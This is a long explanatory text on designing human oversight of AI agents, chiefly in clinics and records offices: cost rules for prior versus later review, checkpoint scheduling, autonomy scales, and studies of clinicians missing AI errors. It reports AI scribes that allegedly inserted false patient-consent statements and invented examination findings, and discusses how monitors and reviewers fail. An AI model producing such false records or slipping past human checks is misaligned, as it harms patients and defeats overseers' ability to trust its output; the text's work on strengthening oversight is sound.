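Later review gives a wrong action time to do damage, so correcting it usually costs more. Prior approval makes every action wait, including all the correct ones. Suppose that correcting a mistake costs *k*₁ before the action takes effect and *k*₂ afterwards, and that waiting costs *d* per action. If both checks catch the same share of errors, prior approval is better when:

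*s* × *p* × (*k*₂ − *k*₁) > *d*

Suppose that correcting a wrong renewal costs $2,000 after the patient has taken the pills for a week. Approving renewals in advance then saves about $24 per renewal, far more than an hour's wait would normally cost. If restoring a wrongly deleted file from backup costs $2 and preventing the deletion would have cost $1, approving deletions in advance saves only about a cent per deletion, so the manager should let the agent work and read the list in the morning.

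Reversibility matters so much because later review can reduce the harm from an action only if some of that harm can be undone. When none of it can, *k*₂ equals *H*, and the review may at most prevent the next mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that asking the user about an irreversible step after the agent has taken it is "notification rather than control".

Whether an action can be reversed depends on when somebody notices the error. A 30-day backup doesn't help a manager who learns of a wrong deletion a year later, when a lawyer asks for the file. It would also have expired before Anthropic found the false police tip, after 72 days. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) includes reversibility in a broader test for AI that physically handles patients. An institution should ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse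 it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay within bounds. The answers should limit what the system may do, however competent it has proved. The same test suits software that sends orders. A pharmacy that holds new orders for an hour gives staff time to interrupt them, which may take less work than having a doctor read each one more slowly.

Irreversible harm can still be small. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review code, treats even a deletion as a finite loss whose size depends on backups, logs, compensation and ways to roll it back. An agent does not need a person's approval to permanently delete a duplicate of a public brochure.

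### Whether the checker can see the mistake

The catch rate, *s*, depends heavily on whether the checker has evidence that did not come from the agent. A doctor who compares an order with the laboratory's own kidney result can catch a dose that is too high. If the screen shows only the agent's statement that kidney function is normal, the doctor can check whether the order fits the statement but not whether the statement is true. For errors in the statement itself, *s* is close to zero, and reading for longer will not raise it.

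An agent's record of its own steps is weak evidence that it acted correctly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people reading a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped users find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Sending the riskiest cases to a reviewer can waste time if the reviewer cannot correct the errors in them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) simulated a reviewer with time for 144 of 720 answers. Ranking the answers by risk gave the reviewer about 43 wrong answers that they could correct. Ranking them by what review could correct raised that number to about 102, although both queues contained nearly the same number of wrong answers. The second ranking did well on altered numbers but excluded every answer that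 overstated or misstated its scope. An office that uses it needs another way to find the errors its reviewers handle badly.

Some errors are invisible in any single case. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes how this happens with bias against a group of patients. One delayed referral looks like an ordinary judgement, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds. The paper recommends that institutions use local audits to identify the affected contexts in advance, so that cases in those contexts automatically get closer review.

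### Sorting an agent's actions into four groups

Pan and colleagues also propose that clinics divide the workflow into separate tasks, give each a provisional tier, raise the tier if certain triggers apply, and then decide who may act. The following version of this procedure applies the cost rule and also works for a records office.

1. List each action and what it changes outside the software. "Renewing prescriptions" is too broad, because drafting an order and sending it are separate steps with different risks.
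2. Find out whether any law, licensing rule, contract or policy requires a check. If so, that requirement is the minimum.
3. Estimate the harm to everyone affected, and work out the error rate above which a check would pay. Unless there is good evidence that the agent errs less often, check every action.
4. For actions that need individual checks, compare the time until someone would notice a mistake with the time in which they could still undo it. Require prior approval if the harm would come first. Otherwise, review each action afterwards.
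5. Where individual checks cost more than they save, ask whether one fault could repeat across many actions. If it could, review a sample.
6. Leave the remaining actions without individual checks, keep them in the audit trail, and write down what would move them back to a stricter group.

| Group | When it fits | In a clinic | In a records office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Harm would come before anyone could undo the action | Sending a prescription | Erasing a contract that has no backup |
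| Later review of each | A check pays, and there is time to undo mistakes | Booking a follow-up visit several weeks away | Changing the retention date on a contract |
| Later review of a sample | Single checks cost too much, but a fault could repeat | Assigning routine billing codes | Deleting expired files that stay recoverable for a month |
| No individual check | Harm is small and the person affected notices quickly | Sending an appointment reminder | Renaming a duplicate folder |

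These categories are starting points. A reminder that tells a patient to stop a blood thinner before surgery should be treated as a prescription, whatever the software calls it. In Pan and colleagues' framework, a task moves to a more restrictive tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete, the case falls outside what the institution has validated, or an error would be hard to reverse. They would never delegate chemotherapy dosing or a final diagnosis, but would let software schedule follow-ups under fixed rules, with monitoring afterwards.

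The last group is the most contentious in medicine. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues for letting an AI act alone on a defined subset of patient cases and only assist clinicians with the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes relaxing approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability. The two positions are compatible if the subset consists of cases on which someone has measured the agent's errors.

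### Where the rule can mislead

People using the rule seldom know *p*. A supplier's test result comes from other patients and other records, and the clinic's average may conceal large differences in error rates between groups. An agent that is wrong in 2 percent of renewals might be wrong in 0.5 percent of simple ones and 10 percent of those for patients with failing kidneys. It is usually easier to work out the break-even error rate and judge from the evidence whether the agent's error rate is below it.

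Showing that errors are rare enough to stop checking takes a lot of evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) considers a checker who needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, when an error that slips through wastes ten hours. Checking no longer saves time once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. For the renewals, whose break-even rate is about 0.1 percent, the same method requires auditing roughly 3,000.

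While evidence about an agent's reliability accumulates, underestimating the agent is safer than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, a checker who believes the agent is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the extra errors, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses about seven. Lijo also tested the effect of overconfidence on an AI reviewer checking company briefs. When the reviewer was told that the drafter made a tenth of its actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate. The experiment involved no human reviewers, so it supports the model's logic more than any prediction about doctors.

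The rule also assesses each action separately, although one misread retention rule can make every deletion wrong. Suppose the agent deletes 1,200 files in a night, a wrong deletion does $50 of harm, restoring a file costs $2, and a check costs $1 and catches 60 percent of errors. If 2 percent of deletions are wrong and the errors are unrelated, a check saves about $0.58 on average, which is less than it costs. Now suppose there is instead a 2 percent chance that the agent has misread the retention rule and deleted all 1,200 files wrongly. Checking the first file could then save about $690 on average, because finding one error exposes the rest. Each further check saves less, and after about eight, the next would cost more than it saves. This is the best argument for reviewing a sample, and it is also why the manager should read the first results of a new rule before the agent applies it to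 the whole drive.

The calculation goes wrong if *H* includes only the checker's own losses. Suppose a clinic expects an average wrong renewal to cost it $200 in claims and complaints and to do the patient $4,800 of harm. For the clinic, the $3 check saves about $2, so a manager watching the budget would drop it. Counting the patient's harm raises the saving to about $60. Even with the full harm included, an average cannot settle who should bear the risk, because time saved on other people's renewals does little for the patient who is injured.

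A check can also do harm, which the simple rule ignores. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated a classifier for environmental data that was right 92.7 percent of the time on its own. Sending its uncertain cases to a reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. A reviewer who was right 95 percent of the time raised it to 93.6 percent. To account for this, let *f* be the chance that the checker spoils or blocks a correct action and *D* the damage that does. The check is then worth making when:

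*s* × *p* × (*H* − *k*) > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

If a doctor wrongly stops one correct renewal in a hundred and each stoppage costs $200, these mistakes add about $2 to the average cost of a check. That hardly matters while the agent errs in 2 percent of cases, but if its error rate falls to 0.15 percent, the check saves about $4.50 and costs $5. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania professor who expects autonomous clinical AI, similarly says that human oversight may make results worse as the models become more accurate. Whether it does so for a particular task depends on the measured error rates of both the agent and the clinician.

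Checks also compete for the same person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models approval fatigue, without using human reviewers, and finds that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe. Suppose that a doctor who checks 30 renewals a day also has to approve 100 reminders, and that the extra requests lower the catch rate on renewals from 60 to 55 percent. Checking the reminders prevents about $30 of harm a day but lets through about $150 more harm on the renewals, not counting the cost of the doctor's time.

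When a statute requires a check, the calculation cannot justify skipping it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* also treats human authority as a hard constraint that no error rate can override. A statute's wording may also rule out checking only a sample of outputs. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a Utah draft from November 2026 defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Under such a law, a clinic can still use the rule to decide how thorough the check should be, or whether the task is worth giving to an agent.

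### What the autonomy levels add

Liu and Liu's five-level scale, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, runs from software that only informs (A0) to software that manages care and adapts as it goes (A4). Two boundaries on this scale matter most when deciding which actions to check.

The *action-enablement boundary* lies between A1, where the doctor reads a suggestion and writes the order, and A2, where the doctor only confirms an order that the software has prepared. At A2, the doctor no longer types the dose, which was one occasion to think about it, so the confirmation has to provide another.

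The *delegation boundary* lies between A2 and A3. At A3 and above, the agent acts without case-by-case authorisation. Actions that need prior approval stay at A2. Those in the other three groups in the table are at A3 or higher, even if someone reviews every action the next morning. A clinic that moves renewals from prior approval to a daily list has therefore delegated them, and should not describe the change as a more convenient way of signing.

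Liu and Liu assign a level based on who holds the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. They then describe how strongly the software influences the decision, how far into the future its actions reach, and whether its scope can change. A reminder and a series of automatic dose changes over six months could both run without case-by-case approval, but an early error in the dose changes would have much longer to accumulate.

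In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, clinical risk is partly separate from the autonomy level and also depends on how invasive the procedure is, how vulnerable the patient is, and whether anyone can reverse the result. An agent that sends reminders at A3 may need no individual checks, while a chemotherapy dose suggested at A1 needs careful scrutiny. A clinic needs both the level and the harm estimate to choose a group.

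Liu and Liu propose that institutions keep two documents for each delegated action. An *automation scope of practice* records what the software may do and under what conditions. An *autonomy safety case* links that permission to evidence from the place where the software runs and lists the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions are not met, the institution should withhold the action, move it to a lower level of autonomy or suspend it. They regard greater autonomy as optional, so an action may stay at A2 indefinitely.

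### Checkpoints within a long task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and a person has to decide when to check them. If they check only at the end, they may find that the second step was wrong and everything after it has to be redone. Checking after every step takes so long that they might as well do the job themselves.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. Most followed the same sequence: they *confirmed* whether the result looked right, *diagnosed* the error by going through the steps from the beginning, *corrected* it, and waited while the agent *redid* the rest.

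The model turns this sequence into a timetable. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next look after step *j*. If every step takes the same time to inspect and to redo, the expected time still needed to finish the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *C* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right, the product of their individual accuracies. *F*(*m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one, and the sum runs over every step where that could happen. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, using the best later checkpoints. A computer can solve this by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

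In an image-editing task, for example, a user might need 10 seconds to confirm a result and 3 to inspect a step, and the agent might need 10 to redo a step. If step 2 is wrong, the agent has to redo three steps (30 seconds) if the user checks after step 4, but eleven steps (110 seconds) if the user checks only after step 12. The model places checkpoints closer together where the agent is unreliable and further apart where confirming takes longer.

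The equation rests on four assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong; the user does not know the task well and so has to search from the beginning; an early error spoils later steps; and once a user has verified a step, all the earlier ones count as correct. It also depends on users always recognising an error when they look, but in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, participants failed to identify an error that was there.

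Zhou and colleagues then tested the timetable on 48 people from a university community. They supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent to the time when it came late.

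Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look for errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how they would behave after a hundred correct renewals. It also used per-step accuracies of 87.5 to 93 percent, at which an agent would complete each task without a mistake only about one time in three. Agents have improved greatly since, and the model includes fewer checkpoints as accuracy rises. In a simulated 16-step task with 99 percent accuracy per step, only the check at the end remains.

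That schedule saves time but may not prevent harm, because the model only accounts for time. At 99 percent accuracy per step, about 15 percent of 16-step runs still contain an error. If step 9 mistakenly sends a prescription or erases a file, the user finds out at step 16, when redoing the step no longer helps. The assumption about earlier steps can also fail here. If an agent emails a patient's record to the wrong address and then to the right one, everything on the final screen looks correct.

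Zhou and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and leave mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work. A designer can add them by placing a checkpoint immediately before every action that needs prior approval and letting the model place the others. Each mandatory checkpoint has to show the person the action itself. Someone who approved a plan to "renew the usual medication" at the start has not seen the dose, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in such a detail.

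## Checking what an agent writes and orders in a clinic

A clinician needs an independent source to catch omissions as well as false statements. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) point out that a fluent summary gives no sign that something is missing, so the reader has to go back to the source record. They cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries, in which reviewers rated a language model's summaries as highly overall as doctors' summaries but found more errors in them, mostly omissions.

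Checking every line of a draft against the source, however carefully, shows a doctor what the agent invented or changed, but not what it left out. To find omissions, the doctor also has to go through the source and look for anything missing from the draft.

### The visit note

Many clinics use an *AI scribe*, software that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note from it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that reviews of these products have found omissions, statements attributed to the wrong person and subtle fabrications, and that no product was consistently free of errors. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44 percent of 141 British general practitioners who used a scribe reported finding errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor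 or insignificant. More than a third said that errors were more common when several people were in the room, and a similar share said they were more common for patients with complex histories.

Suppose an elderly man comes in with his daughter, who mentions that penicillin gives her a rash, and the agent's draft note lists the allergy as his. The entry looks plausible, but it could keep him from getting the right antibiotic years later. The doctor can catch the error by asking who said they had the allergy.

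A check of the note could go in this order:

1. Before opening the draft, write down in a few words why the patient came, what the examination showed and what happens next.
2. Check the name, date of birth and visit date. A note in the wrong chart gives one patient a false history and leaves a gap in another's.
3. Look for each item from the first step in the draft, and add what is missing.
4. Read the examination findings and delete any that nobody made. "Lungs clear" is easy to accept even if the doctor never listened to the lungs.
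5. Compare drugs, doses and allergies with the medication and allergy lists, and test values with the laboratory's own report.
6. Check who said what, and check every statement that someone gave advice or agreed to something.
7. If memory does not settle a point, play that part of the recording.

The check starts with the doctor's memory because reading the draft may alter it, and because it fades. A doctor who signs Monday's notes on Friday remembers little to compare them with. The recording lasts longer, but it contains only what people said, not what the doctor saw or felt, and the supplier may delete it within weeks.

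The patient may have no access to the recording of a visit. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge in 2026 treated exam-room audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. If other courts agree, the doctor's check may be the only time anyone compares the note with the conversation.

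### When the note records consent that nobody gave

A complaint against Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, alleges that its scribe software, Abridge, automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of being recorded and "consented", even when this had not happened. A doctor can easily miss this type of error when reading a note. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. According to the complaint, Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025. de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports that a patient, Jose Saucedo, learned that a clinic had recorded his July appointment only when he read his notes. The complaint says that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him that the audio could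 stay on the supplier's servers for about a month.

His lawyers filed the proposed class action in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. They estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and they want damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the case was still open in April 2026, so these remain allegations, and anyone citing the case should check its current status with the San Diego Superior Court. Patients have since brought similar suits over Abridge against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. In November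 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported another in Pennsylvania.

If the allegation is true, every doctor who signed such a note vouched for a false statement about their own conduct. They could have recognised the error from memory in seconds, but people soon stop noticing a sentence that appears in every note. The recording is a poor check because a doctor who asks properly does so before it starts, so the audio may not include the question. Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking, but that does not show that anyone used it. It would be safer to remove automatic consent statements from the template and have the person who asks enter the patient's answer at the time.

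### The reply to a patient

Agents also draft replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's website. A patient may read a reply within minutes, so the doctor has to check the draft before the clinic sends it. The doctor should compare it with the patient's message and chart.

A check should first establish who wrote the message and about whom, since parents write for children and adult children write for their parents. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a test of GPT-4 on messages about patients aged 12 to 17. The model recognised when someone else was writing for the patient 76 percent of the time. It disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1 percent of cases. That rate is low, but a reply that tells a mother about her daughter's contraception causes harm as soon as she reads it.

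The doctor should read the patient's message before the draft and decide whether it is urgent and what the answer must cover. Suppose a patient who has just started a blood-pressure drug asks whether to take it with food, then mentions that her lips have been a little swollen since yesterday. Swollen lips can be the start of a dangerous reaction to some of these drugs. If the draft answers only the question about food, a doctor who reads it first may approve it because everything in it is correct. A doctor who reads the message first will probably ring the patient.

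The clinician next checks the facts in the draft, such as the current drugs, the date and value of the latest result, and any appointment it mentions. The instructions need the closest reading because the patient will act on them. The clinician can check tone last. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that reviewers often rated AI drafts at least as clear and informative as clinicians' own replies, and that several studies found them more empathetic. A warm, well-organised reply is therefore not evidence that its facts are right.

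### The prepared order

In the blood-pressure example, the agent has prepared an order and the doctor is about to sign it. The doctor should first confirm which patient the order is for, because every later comparison uses that patient's chart. The doctor can then check each of the other parts of the order against its own source.

| Part of the order | Compare it with | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
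| Patient | The name and date of birth of the person just seen | The previous patient's chart was still open |
| Drug | The doctor's own decision, the allergy list and the current medication list | A similar name, or a second drug of the same kind |
| Dose | The laboratory's latest kidney result, with its date; for a child, today's weight | An old result, or pounds taken for kilograms |
| Frequency | The doctor's own decision and a prescribing reference | A weekly drug ordered daily |
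| Quantity and refills | The date of the next visit or blood test | Refills that outlast a test the patient needs |

A doctor can't always spot a wrong dose by looking at the dose alone. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 18 kilograms (about 40 pounds) needs 270 milligrams of a painkiller. If the agent reads 40 pounds as 40 kilograms, it orders 600 milligrams, which would be an ordinary dose for an adult. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to check the weight and do the multiplication.

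The note is a poor check on the order if the same agent wrote both. An agent that mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" will put 50 milligrams in each, so the two will match. The medication list has the same weakness if the agent updates it, and even an accurate list shows what doctors prescribed rather than what the patient takes. Asking the patient or looking at the pharmacy's record solves both problems.

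Doctors sometimes act on wrong automated output when they order treatment. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. In another study, wrong alerts in an electronic prescribing system increased prescribing errors overall. The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that an order is right.

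### How many errors clinicians catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and let them edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use.

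So their catch rate was about 33 percent, well below the 60 percent assumed for prescription renewals in the cost example. At 33 percent, a $3 check of a renewal would still save about $33 on average but leave an expected loss of about $67.

Training in AI does not prevent the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised doctors to receive either error-free advice from a language model or advice containing mistakes. The doctors could choose whether to consult it. According to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, all were registered in Pakistan and had completed at least 10 hours of training with such models. Patel, who writes a newsletter on health-care technology, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent and the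 other group 14 points lower. The other group's rate of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower.

The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so it cannot show how the doctors would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below what the professionals achieved without help.

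Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) closely appraises nine studies, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell much further, from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

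Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a stronger effect of experience. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45.3 percent of cases, down from 77.3 percent. For residents in their last two years, the figure fell only from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. The cases described the findings in writing, so an advanced resident could work out the answer from the text, whereas the mammogram readers first had to interpret the images.

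Outside experiments, clinicians do not check everything AI writes. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT, reported checking an average of 70.3 percent of outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Of these users, 64.3 percent had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Skipping review of three notes in ten would breach the Texas rule on reviewing AI-created records where that rule applies.

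Users who trusted the software more checked less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Users who had encountered a serious error checked 74.1 percent of outputs, while the others checked 63.5 percent. The survey cannot establish whether trust reduces checking or whether people who rarely check see few errors and so keep their trust. It also relies on people's own estimates, and some of them may sensibly skip documents they consider safe. Only about one in five respondents knew of any hospital guidance on the subject.

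### Why one trial found no copying

The largest trial suggests the opposite. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. A control group saw the specialist without using PreA.

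To test whether doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of PreA patients from those of the control group. It did no better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of PreA notes the classifier found with the share of notes it labelled PreA that were correct. The groups also did not differ detectably in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

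The PreA study is good evidence against wholesale copying, but its design made copying difficult. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone, so they could not paste it into the chart and would have had to write down any error themselves. They then talked to and examined the patient, which gave them evidence that had not come from the chatbot. In the Biro simulation, doctors started with a finished reply that would go out, errors included, unless they changed it.

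The trial also did not measure how often doctors caught PreA's errors. The reports contained no planted errors, and expert reviewers rated PreA's diagnoses at about 4.5 out of 5. The classifier could not have distinguished a doctor who adopted a correct diagnosis from one who reached it alone, because both would write much the same note. When the doctors' notes could be compared with the report, they agreed with it more than 90% of the time. This could be because the reports were good, because doctors followed them, or both.

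Simulations can overstate or understate how well people catch errors. Faulty advice is usually much more common in them than in a clinic, which should keep participants alert, but no real patient suffers if they are careless. How well review works also depends on the type of error. *For the record*, a review of note-taking software, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, but something a language model invents usually fits the sentence around it, so a reviewer is less likely to spot it without consulting another source.

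So the low catch rates are a warning about one arrangement, in which a clinician receives a finished, plausible text, has no immediate need to consult anything else, and can approve the text by leaving it alone. They do not show that clinicians are incapable of checking.

### Which remedies have evidence

The easiest remedy is to form one's own view first. Liu, Han and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a method of supervision in which trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's recommendation. Sánchez recommends much the same to clinicians, who would then treat the output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. This makes sense because a doctor who has already decided on 5 milligrams will notice 50, but Sánchez presents the approach as a concept whose effects nobody has estimated. The PreA doctors read the report before they saw the patient and still showed no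 sign of copying it, so being able to gather one's own evidence may matter more than forming a view first. When an agent drafts a note or an order, the doctor has just seen the patient, so writing down a few words before reading the draft takes almost no effort and is worth doing anyway.

Another remedy is to link each statement in a draft to its source, such as a passage in the recording or a laboratory result. The evidence for this is indirect. Liu, Han and colleagues report that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, so a link that opens the kidney result with one click should help. But links cannot reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link, and the doctor still has to open each link and read the source. The redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* barely improved accuracy, which is some reason for caution.

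Links give the doctor evidence from outside the agent, unlike explanations, in which the agent itself gives reasons for its output. According to the same review, explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Marking uncertain output has the best direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained doctors, who worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained a serious deliberate error. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

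The interval is wide, so the true benefit may be small. The doctors received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Qazi and colleagues based the rating on the averaged judgements of three language models from different families, not on ChatGPT's own confidence, so the traffic light was in effect a second opinion. A clinic that displays only an agent's confidence in its own work should not expect the same result. If all three models make the same mistake, the light will be green on a wrong answer.

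A doctor's own short list catches what the agent left out, links to sources expose what it made up, and a second opinion shows which cases need attention. None of these reveals that the agent has opened the wrong patient's chart, because the linked sources will come from that chart too.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

AI scribes save physicians a modest amount of time on notes, even when full checks aren't required. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) randomised 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. Compared with usual practice, the time physicians spent in each note fell by 9.5 percent with one scribe and by a statistically insignificant 1.7 percent with the other. These figures account for time spent editing drafts, but the physicians chose how carefully to check, so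 some of the saving may have come from checking too little.

In the simulation studies in *For the record*, the software drafted a note for a 15-minute visit in about a minute, and clinicians then took 4.5 minutes on average to edit it. Editing notes for 25 patients a day would therefore take almost two hours. Whether the software saves a clinic time depends on how long its doctors took to write notes themselves, which varies a great deal.

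The Romanian users believed AI saved them 26 minutes a day. At 25 notes a day and three minutes per check, checking the 30 percent they now skip would take about 22 minutes, nearly all of the saving. After adjusting for differences between users and non-users, Stoiacovici and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how burdensome the two groups rated documentation, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

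Replies to patients leave even less time for checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing might offset. Opening the chart to check one laboratory value can take longer than that. Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts did not consistently reduce the work and in some cases could add editing. In the pilots covered by the scoping review of patient messaging, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many still felt less burdened, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing from scratch, but that doesn't show that they saved time or that their replies were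 accurate.

PreA saved time differently, by shortening consultations. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading its report, compared with 4 seconds on the control group's report of age and sex, but their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. The net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. The specialists did not need a separate session to check the report because they could test its claims against the patient's answers during the consultation. These were very short appointments in crowded hospitals, so other clinics may not see the same gain.

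A clinic can apply the same idea by checking notes and orders during the visit. The doctor reads the drug, dose and plan aloud to the patient, who can say that the allergy is their daughter's or that they stopped taking one of the pills in March. This takes perhaps half a minute and catches errors that nobody could find later from the draft. To judge whether the software is worth its price, the clinic should time everything from opening the draft to signing it, and have someone compare a few signed notes with the visit recordings before the supplier deletes them.

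## Moving from checking every action to checking a sample

Doctors who check every prescription an agent prepares also collect evidence about the agent's reliability. If they find very little wrong, the clinic may stop requiring approval for each prescription and check only a sample after they are sent. How many prescriptions the doctors should check before that change depends partly on what share of the agent's errors they would notice.

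### Utah's three stages of review

Utah is testing this approach on real patients. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through software from the company Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the service covers about 190 medicines and charges the patient $4. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

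Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before the software sends it to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards, which puts the agent at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. After that, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and analyse referred cases every quarter.

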